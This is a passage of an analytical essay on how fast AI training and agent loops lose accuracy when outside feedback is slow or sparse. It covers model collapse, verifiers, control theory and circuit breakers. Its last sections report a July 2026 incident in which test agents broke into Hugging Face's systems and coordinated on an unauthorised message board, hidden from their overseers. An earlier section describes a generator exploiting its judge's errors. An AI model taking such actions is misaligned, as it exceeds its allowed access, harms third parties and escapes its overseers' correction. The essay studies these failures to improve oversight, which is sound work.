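Small errors add up when an agent needs several correct answers in a row. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability δ, the chance of completing k steps is at most δ^k. Ding and Wang's example is a six-step purchase, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. The purchase succeeds 53% of the time when δ is 0.9 and 26% of the time when δ is 0.8.

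These figures assume that the agent never retries a step. If it could recognise every error and retry each failed step once, δ would rise from 0.9 to 0.99 and the success rate from 53% to 94%. Retrying would work for a page that failed to load, but not for an outdated price, because a second search would probably return the same page. The loop would need an independent source, such as the supplier's current stock records.

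Ding and Wang recommend commercial supply networks as a source of reliable feedback, because there is no ambiguity about whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. They work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces and would benefit if AI developers took this advice. Their proposal would also slow the loop, because a shipment may take weeks to arrive.

### Text written by AI

AI now writes some of the text that web searches return, and it's hard to know how much. Suppose a detector flags 40% of new pages as AI-written. If it catches 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true share is

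(0.40 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 41%

If the detector wrongly flags 20% of human-written pages, the same 40% implies a true share of only about 29%. The share may also be much higher among new pages than among all pages, and neither figure measures how often AI-written pages reach the top of search results.

For an AI loop, where a text's facts come from matters more than who wrote it. An AI-written report of yesterday's football match contains new information if the AI worked from the actual score. An AI-written summary of ten old articles contains none, although it may be easier to read. Ding and Wang argue similarly that AI can produce unlimited text for training, but outside evidence that the text is true is scarce.

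Rewritten pages can also make a claim look better supported than it is. If nine of ten pages paraphrase the tenth, the loop has only one independent observation.

The most direct problem is that a loop can find its own output. A coding agent that searches for a way to fix a bug may find a post written by another copy of the same model. Unless somebody tested the fix first, the post gives the agent little that its own model couldn't have produced. That part of the web has then become part of the loop instead of a source of outside information. Restricting searches to pages from before chatbots became common would avoid most AI-written text, but it would cut off new facts. Tracing each claim back to a measurement or an official record would keep new facts coming in but make searches slower.

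| Channel | Latency | Bandwidth | What is new in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed code | Often seconds for a unit test, hours to months for a training run | At most 1 bit on average per pass/fail result, and often more with error messages | What the program does, including how a newly trained model performs |
| Simulator | Close to real time for one robot arm when 131,072 run together | Up to 111,000 hours of robot-arm experience an hour, but far less for complicated physics | Consequences of known rules that the loop couldn't work out for itself, but no new facts about the real world |
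| Web search | Seconds for published facts, possibly months for facts nobody has published yet | High until the loop has used up the relevant stock, then no faster than publication | Observations and experimental results from other people, mixed with copies and AI-written text |

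## What a loop loses when fast sources replace slow ones

When a loop speeds up but its outside sources don't, each round contains less outside information. Suppose a loop receives 1,000 fresh items a day from people and laboratories, and produces 10,000 items of its own in every round. If F is the number of fresh items a day, n the number of rounds a day and S the number of self-produced items per round, then

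fresh share = (F/n) / (F/n + S)

| Rounds a day | Fresh items per round | Fresh share | Self-produced items per fresh item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 4 | 250 | 2.4% | 40 |
| 24 | 42 | 0.4% | 240 |

The calculation assumes that the loop uses each fresh item in only one round and that more rounds mean more self-produced material. If a faster loop spread the same 10,000 items over its 24 rounds, the fresh share would stay at 9.1%.

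### Losses from repeated copying

A fresh share of 0.4% is less alarming than it looks, because the loop still receives 1,000 fresh items a day. The harm comes from the extra copying. In Le's model of a series of AI models, the next model knows a fact if the fresh material supplies it, which has probability φ. Otherwise, the fact has to survive copying, with probability σ, and still be true, with probability 1 − u. In the long run, the share of facts that the models know is

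q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

Suppose a day's fresh material covers 10% of the facts, and 1% of the facts change each day. With perfect copying, the loop ends up with 92% of the facts at one round a day and 91% at 24 rounds, so speed makes almost no difference. But if every copy loses 1% of the facts, the loop ends up with 85% at one round a day and only 29% at 24, because the faster loop makes 24 times as many copies for the same amount of fresh material.

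Le measured such losses by training series of very simple language models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks, some taken from the book and the rest written by the previous model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text.

| Material for each new model | Rare words left after 12 generations | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
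| No fresh text | 20% | 7.7-fold |
| 10% fresh | 49% | 2.8-fold |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 1.6-fold |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 1.3-fold |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 1.3-fold |

A loop with a 9.1% fresh share would be close to the second row, where the loss had levelled off. A loop with a 0.4% share would probably be much closer to the first row. It would also get there sooner, since 12 generations take 12 days at one round a day but 12 hours at 24 rounds a day.

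A pretrained language model lost less. After ten generations, it kept 59% of its rare words without fresh text and 69% with 10% fresh text. Each generation started again from the original pretrained weights, which seem to have supplied words that the copied text had lost. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the model and its training before the loop began.

### Conditions for stability

Theorists have tried to work out how much self-produced material a loop can tolerate. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study models that retrain on real data mixed with their own and each other's output. Let λ be the weight of the synthetic data relative to the real data, which is 10 in the daily loop above and 240 in the hourly one. Small disturbances die out from round to round if

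λ < α / (M‖W‖ − (α − Lε))

Here α describes how firmly the real data hold the model in place, and M how strongly a change in one model's output affects the next model. ‖W‖ is the most the network of models can amplify a disturbance, and Lε grows with the gap between the models' output and the real data.

If a single model has α, M and ‖W‖ all equal to 1 and Lε equal to 0.05, the limit on λ is 20. The daily loop is then stable, but the hourly loop is not guaranteed to be. If models also trained on each other's output and this raised M‖W‖ to 1.1, the limit would fall to about 6.7, and the daily loop would no longer be guaranteed to be stable either. With a single model and no gap, λ would have no limit.

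So no single share of fresh data is safe for every loop. Meeting the condition is enough to make a loop stable, but a loop that doesn't meet it may still be stable. The theory assumes that each model has unlimited samples, so it leaves out the sampling losses that removed Darwin's rare words. A loop that meets the condition could therefore still lose rare facts.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each model's output to the original stories and found that the results change if the loop keeps its old data. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a loop starts with 10,000 real measurements, estimates their average, generates 10,000 artificial measurements around that estimate and repeats the process. If each set replaces the last, every round adds as much sampling error as the first, so after 100 sets the variance of the estimate is 100 times that of the first estimate.

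If the loop keeps every set, the error in the second set affects only half the data, the error in the third affects a third, and so on. The variance after 100 sets is then

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/100² ≈ 1.63

times that of the first, and it never exceeds 1.65 times. The real measurements make up only 1% of the final data, but they have limited the error from the start.

Training on all the accumulated data soon becomes expensive, so developers may train on a fixed-size sample of it, which protects less. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained image generators on their predecessors' images, starting from as many as 32,768 real ones. The early models produced new images, but later ones could only copy their training images. The shift happened faster with smaller training sets, and they report that it also occurs when models train on a fixed-size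 sample of accumulated images. They cite earlier work that found the loss of variance too slow to matter in practice, but they saw quality and diversity fall quickly.

A developer could instead reserve half of every round for old real data, so that its share would stay the same however fast the loop ran. This would protect old knowledge but add nothing new. In Le's experiment with invented facts, models that inherited their predecessors' weights and received 30% fresh text answered 65% of questions correctly when the facts never changed. When 40% of the facts changed between generations, they answered 28% correctly and gave outdated answers to another 21%.

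### What a verifier supplies

A verifier can partly replace fresh data because each verdict adds some of the verifier's information to the loop, even when it rejects a wrong answer and nobody supplies the right one. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted ones.

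They proved their main result for linear regression, which estimates the numbers in a simple formula from noisy data. Filtering reduces random error, so the estimate can improve at first. But as the rounds continue and the number of accepted items grows, the estimate converges on the verifier's own idea of the answer. Apart from random noise,

distance from the verifier's answer after k rounds ≤ ρ^k × starting distance

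where ρ is a constant below 1.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's answer is 11, and the model starts at 8 and closes 10% of its remaining distance from 11 each round. After ten rounds the model's estimate is 9.95, very close to the true value. After 40 rounds it is 10.96, and the model has lost about half of that gain. Its agreement with the verifier improved throughout, so the loop couldn't have detected from the verdicts that it should stop at round ten. A loop that runs one round an hour would pass its best point within half a day. A stricter verifier would make the estimate converge faster, but still to 11.

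Yi and colleagues saw similar patterns in real models. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. The best version scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. But the strongest verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 digits, so the loop was recovering information that people had already collected. With weaker verifiers, quality stopped improving early or got worse.

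In a second test, a small language model learned to summarise news articles. Its scores rose over the first few of 15 rounds and then levelled off. The verifier compared each summary with a human-written one, so this plateau doesn't show the effect of a biased verifier.

A filter that only checks whether text looks typical can do more harm than no filter. Le kept the half of the generated text that a separate model, trained on other sentences from Darwin's book, rated most likely. Only 2% of the rare words survived 12 generations, compared with 20% when Le kept a random half. Rare words make a sentence less likely, so this filter systematically removed them.

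### Judges that go stale

Li and colleagues recommend a signal that stays fixed while the model changes. But a fixed judge can also become inaccurate, because the outputs it judges keep changing. Chen and Pan (2026) demonstrated this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* with an image generator that can also interpret images. They trained the generator using its own judgement of how well an image matched its written description as the reward. They then checked it against three separate scoring models that played no part in this training.

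Chen and Pan trained two versions, five times each. The judge stayed frozen in one version. In the other, it shared trainable weights with the generator, so training the generator also changed the judge.

| | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's ability to rank a fixed set of images (0.5 is chance) | 0.812 throughout | fell from 0.812 to 0.630 |
| Change on the GenEval image benchmark | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
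| Change on the DPG-Bench image benchmark | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |

The generator learned to exploit the frozen judge's mistakes. Its reward rose in all five runs while the outside scores fell. The images still looked coherent and varied but matched their descriptions less well, with a white truck becoming a van, for example.

As training moved the generator away from its starting point, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and the outside scores fell from 0.76 to 0.18 on the generator's latest images. The judge still ranked the fixed images as well as before, so a developer who tested it only on those would have missed the decline.

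Updating the judge without outside information helped only briefly. Chen and Pan ran five more rounds of 2,000 training steps. Between rounds, they retrained the judge on the generator's current images, using the judge's own labels, and froze it again. Its agreement with the outside scores recovered each time and then fell, and the peak dropped from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the fifth.

The outside check used learned models with their own flaws, so some of the disagreement may have come from their errors. Those errors are unlikely to explain all of it, because scores fell on both benchmarks. The experiments covered only image generators, so it is less clear how quickly judges of text or code would become outdated.

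### The price of a cheap verifier

Many companies save money by letting a cheap model answer each question and calling an expensive one only when a verifier rejects the answer. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how many wrong answers such verifiers accept. It used mathematics problems with known solutions, which the verifiers could not see. The cheap models came from the open Qwen2.5 family, and the verifiers were OpenAI models.

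On hard problems, the cheapest verifier accepted 42% of one model's wrong answers, while two stronger verifiers accepted 5% to 9%. But one of the stronger verifiers rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. This sent nearly half the questions to the expensive model and cancelled much of the saving.

The problem got worse as the models producing the answers improved. On easier problems, the same verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to spot. If a loop improves its model but keeps the same verifier, the verifier may therefore catch a shrinking share of the model's errors.

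A loop could also train the cheap model on corrected versions of its rejected answers. This can't directly fix the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If the model starts with an error rate of q₀ and the verifier accepts a fraction β₀ of the errors, Rajput and colleagues argue that the remaining error settles at or below roughly

q₀ × β₀

Of 1,000 hard problems, the model would get 390 wrong, and the cheapest verifier would accept about 164 of those answers. Training on rejected answers could remove the other 226 errors but might leave most of the 164. A perfect verifier would reduce both β₀ and the floor to zero.

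The evidence for this floor is a mathematical argument and a simulation. Rajput and colleagues couldn't measure it in real models because training made the cheap models worse with every teacher they tried. The acceptance rates are more reliable because they don't depend on training.

### Small training runs as a proxy

AI researchers often use a small training run in place of a large one. The small run gives results much sooner, but it may understate the value of the best ideas. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the biggest advances in language models needed a lot of computing to develop and test. He bases this on a preprint he wrote with four colleagues, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which sorts advances by whether they also help small models.

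The largest advance was the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The preprint estimates that it reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 20 to 50, but only at large scale. Layer normalisation, which makes training more stable, helps at any size but reduces computing by a factor of only 1.67. Josephson and his colleagues combined three advances that help at any size in a small version of GPT-2 and measured a total reduction by a factor of about 3.5.

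He also gives an example of an idea whose value was hard to see in small tests. Multi-query attention reduces a model's memory use. Researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so its benefits weren't obvious until models grew.

The team's own experiments used only small models. They did not cover improvements in data or anything that happens after the main training run. The classification rests partly on published results.

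Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the dependence on scale more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, in a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the other advances they tested saved about the same proportion of computing at every size, and together these reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten.

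The trends gave a 3,360-fold total saving when extended to the amount of computing that notable models typically used in 2023. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of this saving on a logarithmic scale.

These results support Josephson's claim that the biggest gains grow with scale, but they weaken his claim that finding them takes large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained only models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the transformer's growing advantage was already visible. A loop may be able to find such ideas with little computing if it tests each one at several sizes. Suppose idea A saves a factor of two at every size, while idea B saves nothing in a small run but gains a factor of 1.5 with each tenfold increase in computing. A would look better in a single small run, but several runs of different sizes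 could reveal B's trend. With 100,000 times as much computing as the small run, B would save a factor of 7.6.

However, the trend has to continue, and Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues extended theirs across about five orders of magnitude. Such extensions can fail. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computing between model size and data. Later researchers found that the rule was wrong, partly because the experiments behind it had used small models. It worked about as well as the correct rule at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but by 2023 the correction was worth a factor of 3.7.

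Small runs can also make bad ideas look good. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A loop would catch this kind of mistake when it tried the idea in a larger model, though that run would fail. If it rejected a good idea after a small run, it might never find out, because the idea wouldn't get a large run.

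Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving even as experiments near the size of the largest models became scarcer. Josephson answers that leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal advances that depend on scale. If so, research doesn't need constant full-sized runs, but a loop restricted to truly small ones would miss many of those advances.

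This problem may matter less for other sources of progress. Epoch AI's article notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that much recent improvement came from better data. It concludes that dependence on scale makes a software intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### Who pays for fresh information

The opening calculation assumed that 1,000 fresh items arrive every day. But people may stop collecting information once they can get an answer from a model. If that halved the supply, the daily loop's fresh share would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%, even if the loop ran no faster.

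Alan Rogers described a similar problem in human culture in 1988. Suppose that knowing the right way to do something is worth 1, finding it out yourself takes away c, and copying someone else takes away nothing. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who found out for themselves (learners), so they are usually right and do better than the learners, and copying spreads. But the world keeps changing, and as more people copy other copiers, more of them are out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 1 − c of the time, because they then do no better than learners. At that point everyone does only as well as they did before anyone copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

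Le applies it to AI by letting people ask a model instead of each other. What they write then becomes training text for the next model. If finding out a fact for yourself uses up 30% of the benefit of knowing it, people keep switching to the model until its accuracy falls to 70%. If 5% of facts change between models and there are no copying errors, 12% of the training text has to come from people who found out for themselves to keep accuracy at that level.

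If the model also writes half of the training text directly, about 25% of people have to keep learning for it to stay accurate enough to be worth asking. If it writes more than 88%, it couldn't stay that accurate even if everyone kept learning.

A higher penalty for learning from a source leads to a less accurate model. If the penalty were 0.6 instead of 0.3, people would keep using the model until it was right only 40% of the time. Waiting is one such penalty, so the slower the accurate source is, the worse a fast substitute can become before people abandon it.

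The paradox weakens when learning costs differ between people. In one of Le's examples, these costs range from 0 to 0.6, with the same average of 0.3, and the model writes 30% of the text. The model's accuracy then settles at 81%. The average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the model, and most of the gain goes to people with high learning costs.

Easy checking helps even when everyone faces the same effort. If checking an answer lowers a person's payoff by 0.05, and people look for the right answer only when the model is wrong, the average payoff rises to 0.93. All these figures come from equations and simulations, and Le hasn't tested this part of the theory with trained models or real users.

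### Whether lost accuracy slows a loop

Losing accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce a loop's speed or reach, but errors slow it when something outside it rejects them. A program with a serious mistake crashes, and a seller doesn't ship an order with an invalid payment. Ding and Wang argue that if an agent's environment responds correctly only a fraction δ of the time, the number of attempts the agent needs to learn a task grows at least in proportion to 1/δ. Their argument concerns unreliable websites and other services, but a model's own mistakes also add up over a long task. If every mistake ends the task, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 98% right has an even chance of completing only 34.

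Plausible errors may not stop a loop. Rajput and colleagues tracked the true error rate of the answers their system delivered and the rate its verifier estimated. As training made the cheap model worse, the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, while the estimate stayed near 3%. A company relying on that estimate would have had no reason to slow down. In Chen and Pan's experiments, the reward rose as the images got worse, so a loop that used its reward to decide when to expand would have expanded.

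Users might abandon an inaccurate model, as they do in Le's theory once they gain more by learning for themselves. That would reduce the loop's reach, but only if people could tell how often the model was wrong. It would also have less effect on a loop whose main user was another AI system.

The effect on AI research depends on what the loop gets wrong. False beliefs about how to train better models waste compute and slow capability gains. But if the loop is wrong about whether a model is honest or whether its advice helps people, the model's benchmark scores may not change, so the loop could keep getting more capable while its beliefs about what people want become less accurate.

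The experiments on copying, verifiers and stale judges can't show how often lost accuracy slows loops down, because the researchers decided in advance how many rounds to run. A better test would let loops choose their own tasks and gain more computing power by completing them. Researchers could give some loops a fresh share of 9% and others 0.4%, then record how many tasks each loop finished, how long those tasks were and how much computing power the loop gained. They would also need accurate checks hidden from the loops. If the loops with the smaller fresh share did worse on the hidden checks but gained just as much computing power, their loss of accuracy would not be slowing them down.

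## Whether late or sparse correction can restrain a fast loop

A late answer can be as accurate as a prompt one, but by the time it arrives the loop may have done something that nobody can undo. Whether slow or occasional answers can restrain a loop depends mainly on whether the loop has to wait for them and how fast its errors grow in the meantime.

### Waiting for approval or running on

Suppose a loop completes a round every hour and a reviewer takes 24 hours to check its work. If the loop has to wait for approval after every round (a blocking channel), each round takes 25 hours. If it doesn't have to wait (a non-blocking channel), it completes another 24 rounds before the verdict arrives.

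The loop could also stop for approval less often. If it stops once every k rounds, the average time per round is

1 + 24/k hours

| Rounds between approvals | Average time per round | Most rounds that can go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 hours | 1 |
| 24 | 2 hours | 24 |
| 168 | 1 hour 9 minutes | 168 |

If each review takes a day, a loop that needs approval every 24 rounds runs at half speed and never gets more than 24 rounds ahead of the reviewer. A loop that keeps running during the review also gets 24 rounds ahead, but loses no speed. If the reviewer is away and takes three days, the loop that needs approval still stops after 24 rounds, while the other completes 72 before the verdict arrives. If the verdict never comes, only the loop that needs approval stops.

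This protection lasts only as long as people keep the rule. For example, the software company that doubled its output let many changes skip human review.

### How much information correction takes

Engineers can use control theory, the study of how to keep machines on course, to calculate exactly how much feedback a simple system needs. In an unstable system, small errors grow unless something corrects them, as when a person balances a stick on a fingertip. In *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, Nair and Evans (2005) ask how little information the feedback can carry before it becomes impossible to stabilise such a system.

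The answer is the data-rate theorem. Tatikonda and Mitter proved a general version, and Nair and Evans were among those who extended it to systems with random disturbances, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). The theorem applies to linear systems, in which an error twice as large grows twice as much. Suppose such a system can go wrong in several independent ways, and that each step multiplies the corresponding errors by g₁, g₂ and so on. Feedback of b bits per step can stabilise it only if

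b > log₂ g₁ + log₂ g₂ + …

The sum includes only errors that grow. Errors that shrink by themselves need no feedback.

If an error doubles every minute, g is 2 and log₂ 2 is 1, so the controller needs more than one bit a minute. Suppose the controller has narrowed the error to a range 8 units wide. A minute later the range is 16 units wide. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can identify which half contains the error, which brings the range back to 8. One bit a minute therefore only offsets the growth and leaves nothing for new disturbances.

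If the range starts 1 unit wide and nothing else disturbs the system, its width after ten minutes depends on the feedback:

| Feedback | Width after ten minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 1,024 |
| One bit every two minutes | 32 |
| One bit a minute | 1 |
| Two bits a minute | 0.001 |

Keeping up with an error that doubles every minute takes one bit a minute. At the ten bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human action, one person could in principle keep up with almost 600 such errors if they were independent. A thousand agents making these errors would be too many. If the errors doubled every ten minutes, the limit would be almost 6,000. These figures are upper limits because they assume that every bit is exactly the one the controller needs, and real review comments are much less efficient.

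The theorem also concerns only the average rate. If an error doubles every minute, sending 61 bits once an hour would make the system mathematically stable, but it would be useless in practice because the error could grow by a factor of about 10¹⁸ between messages.

Unreliable feedback causes a similar problem. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* explains that a channel that carries enough information on average can still fail for long periods, during which uncertainty grows faster than the controller can resolve it. This makes very large errors much more likely than with a reliable channel. A reviewer who gives enough answers over a year but sometimes doesn't respond for a week may pose the same risk.

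### What delay adds

If an error doubles every T minutes and the answer takes d minutes to arrive, the error grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(d/T)

If an error doubles every ten minutes, it grows 64-fold during an hour's delay. A day's delay allows 144 doublings, a factor of about 2 × 10⁴³. Extra bandwidth doesn't help, because even a million bits about the state of the system an hour ago contain no information about a disturbance that began half an hour ago.

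Delay and low bandwidth also each add to human error. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019) reports experiments in which people controlled something using signals that were delayed, coarser, or both. Beyond the error people make anyway, the two together added about as much error as the sum of what each added alone.

*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) argues that delay is also what limits a person balancing a stick. The eye muscles are fast enough, since they respond quickly when a reflex from the inner ear drives them, but balancing a stick relies on vision and conscious thought, which are slower.

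A late correction may also be too weak. Stein (2003), in *Respect the unstable*, warns control engineers about limits on the strength of corrections in unstable systems, where inadequate control has led to deaths. Suppose an error doubles every ten minutes, and a correction at the end of each ten minutes can remove at most 10 units. An error of 9 units doubles to 18 and falls to 8 after the first correction, then to 6, 2 and 0 after the next three. An error of 11 units doubles to 22 and falls only to 12 after the first correction. It is 14 after the second and 18 after the third, and corrections of this size can't stop it from growing.

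A small extra delay can make a recoverable error permanent. An error that starts at 0.1 reaches 6.4 after an hour, and the controller can still remove it. Ten minutes later the error is 12.8, which is too large for the controller to remove.

When delay is short, though, a channel can need little bandwidth. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016) studies controllers that receive a message only when some event triggers it, such as the error crossing a threshold. The message's arrival time therefore carries information. If the delay is short enough, the controller can use this timing to stabilise the system however low the data rate is. Beyond a critical delay, the required rate rises, and it reaches the rate in the data-rate theorem when the delay equals the doubling time, which is ten minutes in the example. An alarm that rarely goes off can therefore be enough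 to control a system if it reaches the controller quickly.

### Where the comparison with AI loops fails

An error in an AI loop could not double 144 times, as it would in a day of ten-minute doublings, because it would run out of agents or files to affect. Going from one agent to 1,200 takes just over ten doublings. A fault that copied itself through a program with 10,000 files would reach all of them in about 13 doublings, or two and a quarter hours if it doubled every ten minutes. The fault would therefore spread no further if it were corrected after a day than after three hours, although the faulty program might keep doing harm.

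Some errors stop growing, such as the sampling error in a loop that keeps all its old data. These errors can still matter, and a loop with a biased verifier needs outside information to detect them.

AI loops are also nonlinear, so their errors may grow slowly and then jump, for instance when an agent gets access to a new system. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* points out that keeping a nonlinear system near a chosen state is a fundamentally different problem from controlling it from any starting state. Similar methods handle both problems in linear systems. A reviewer who can keep a well-behaved loop on course may therefore be unable to recover one that has gone far off course.

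The theorem also assumes that corrections take effect. A company can undo a change to its own program, but it can't make people forget private data that an agent has published.

A laboratory therefore can't use the theorem to work out how many reviewers it needs. The theorem's most useful lesson is that how fast errors grow matters as much as how fast the channel is. A laboratory could measure that growth by planting a harmless mistake in a loop's work and counting how many later outputs inherit it in each round.

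### Fast halts and slow judgement in stock markets

A slow channel can restrain a loop in combination with a faster one. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes how human movement combines slow, accurate vision with fast, inaccurate reflexes, and shows that this combination is optimal in a simplified model. *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* (2022) adds that the fast pathway performs better when the slow one directs its focus.

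Stock exchanges do something similar with circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically stop trading when prices move too far. People choose the thresholds in advance, and a computer applies them. The halt gives traders time to work out what is happening.

The best-known test came in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. An automatic rule then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the contract's price soon began to recover. Many shares kept falling, and a few traded for as little as one cent.

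Five seconds is too short for much human judgement, so this pause probably helped mainly by interrupting automatic selling. Later rules gave people more time. US exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares in 2010. Since 2013, they have also stopped all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, again if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days the index closed down more than 7%, and it didn't reach its lowest point until March 23. The halts stopped trading but couldn't remove the reasons for selling. An industry working group later concluded that they had worked as intended.

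China had a worse experience with the circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices triggered both halts on January 4 and again on January 7, each time reaching the second threshold within minutes of the first halt ending. Regulators suspended the rule after four days. The two thresholds were so close that traders had good reason to sell before the market closed. Economists call this the magnet effect, and a theoretical model by Hui Chen and three colleagues shows how a circuit breaker can make a fall to its threshold more likely. The working group found no significant sign of the effect in the United States in 2020.

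Nobody can rerun a crash without the halt, so it is hard to say how much circuit breakers help overall. There is fairly strong evidence that they give traders time to respond, but much weaker evidence that they lead to better prices. China's case suggests that a badly chosen threshold can make a crash worse. An AI loop would have a magnet effect only if its agents gained by acting before the halt, as they might if their scores depended on finishing first.

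Many AI loops would lose little time to false alarms. If an automatic system halted a loop twice a month without good reason, and a person took 12 hours to restart it each time, the loop would lose 24 of the month's 720 hours, or about 3% of its time.

### The timing of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Published timelines show how fast the agents moved compared with the people who were supposed to oversee them. The times below are in UTC and come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

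| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to earlier unusual activity, and they let the test continue |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI investigates an outage that agents caused |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8, 16:01 | Agents write the first message on a new unauthorised message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
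| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

Nearly 11 days passed between the first message and the alert on July 19, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. The break-in had ended six days earlier. Once inside Hugging Face's systems, the agents went from running code on a single machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so even a reviewer who reported the next day would have been too late to prevent that.

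Three researchers at METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, measured how much the agents communicated (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between its opening at about 23:00 on July 8 and the end of July 13, an average of close to 600 an hour. One person spending 30 seconds on each would have needed almost 15 working weeks to read them.

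In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. By the end of the sixth hour, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The second three hours therefore added only 765 messages, so the early messages didn't follow a doubling curve. Many more agents joined on July 10 and 11, when OpenAI's researchers launched more of them. Much of the growth depended on these launches, which people controlled.

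Two events slowed the agents, and neither resulted from OpenAI noticing the break-in. Many agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, though they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI tools sorting through its security data first revealed the intrusion, and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The intruders had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

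Slow communication within OpenAI added to the problem of slow detection. An internal team had seen agents using an earlier message board around May 26, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. The information took more than 40 days to reach them, far longer than any monitoring tool took to raise an alarm.

The timeline has a weakness as evidence because the times of the alerts and decisions come from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the company's detection and response.

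### Deciding and reporting

A reviewer who can stop a loop needs much less information than one who has to steer it. While the loop is paused, its errors stay the same size. Each growth factor is then 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so the data-rate theorem requires no feedback. Learning that the message board existed could have been enough to justify pausing the 1,200 agents, even though nobody could have guided them by reading everything they wrote.

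The pause has to reach everything, however, and that can take a long time. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19 but didn't report all work with that family of experimental models shut down until July 23. It stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on July 25, and found and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29.

The power to decide when a loop may continue also helps only if people use it well. OpenAI had that power twice before the break-in. On June 27 its staff saw no need to stop the test, and on July 7 the company approved a restart after fixing the weaknesses it had found. An automatic halt on June 27 would have given the staff more time, but they might still have let the test continue. OpenAI now plans to define which warning signs require a response and who may pause or end the work. Such rules might have helped more than a faster alarm.

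Making a loop wait for reviewers' approval before it continues can limit how many rounds go unchecked, however long the reviewers take to answer. Waiting slows the loop, and the limit fails if the reviewers lack important facts or the loop can continue without their approval.

If the channel only reports, its usefulness depends on how quickly errors spread. An error that doubles every month grows by only about 2% in a day, so it is still easy to correct after a report that comes a day late, if somebody acts on the report. If the error doubles every ten minutes, most of the spread is over before the report arrives. People can then repair whatever is reversible and change the rules for later rounds. The alert of July 19 led OpenAI to stop its agents, but it came too late to protect Hugging Face.
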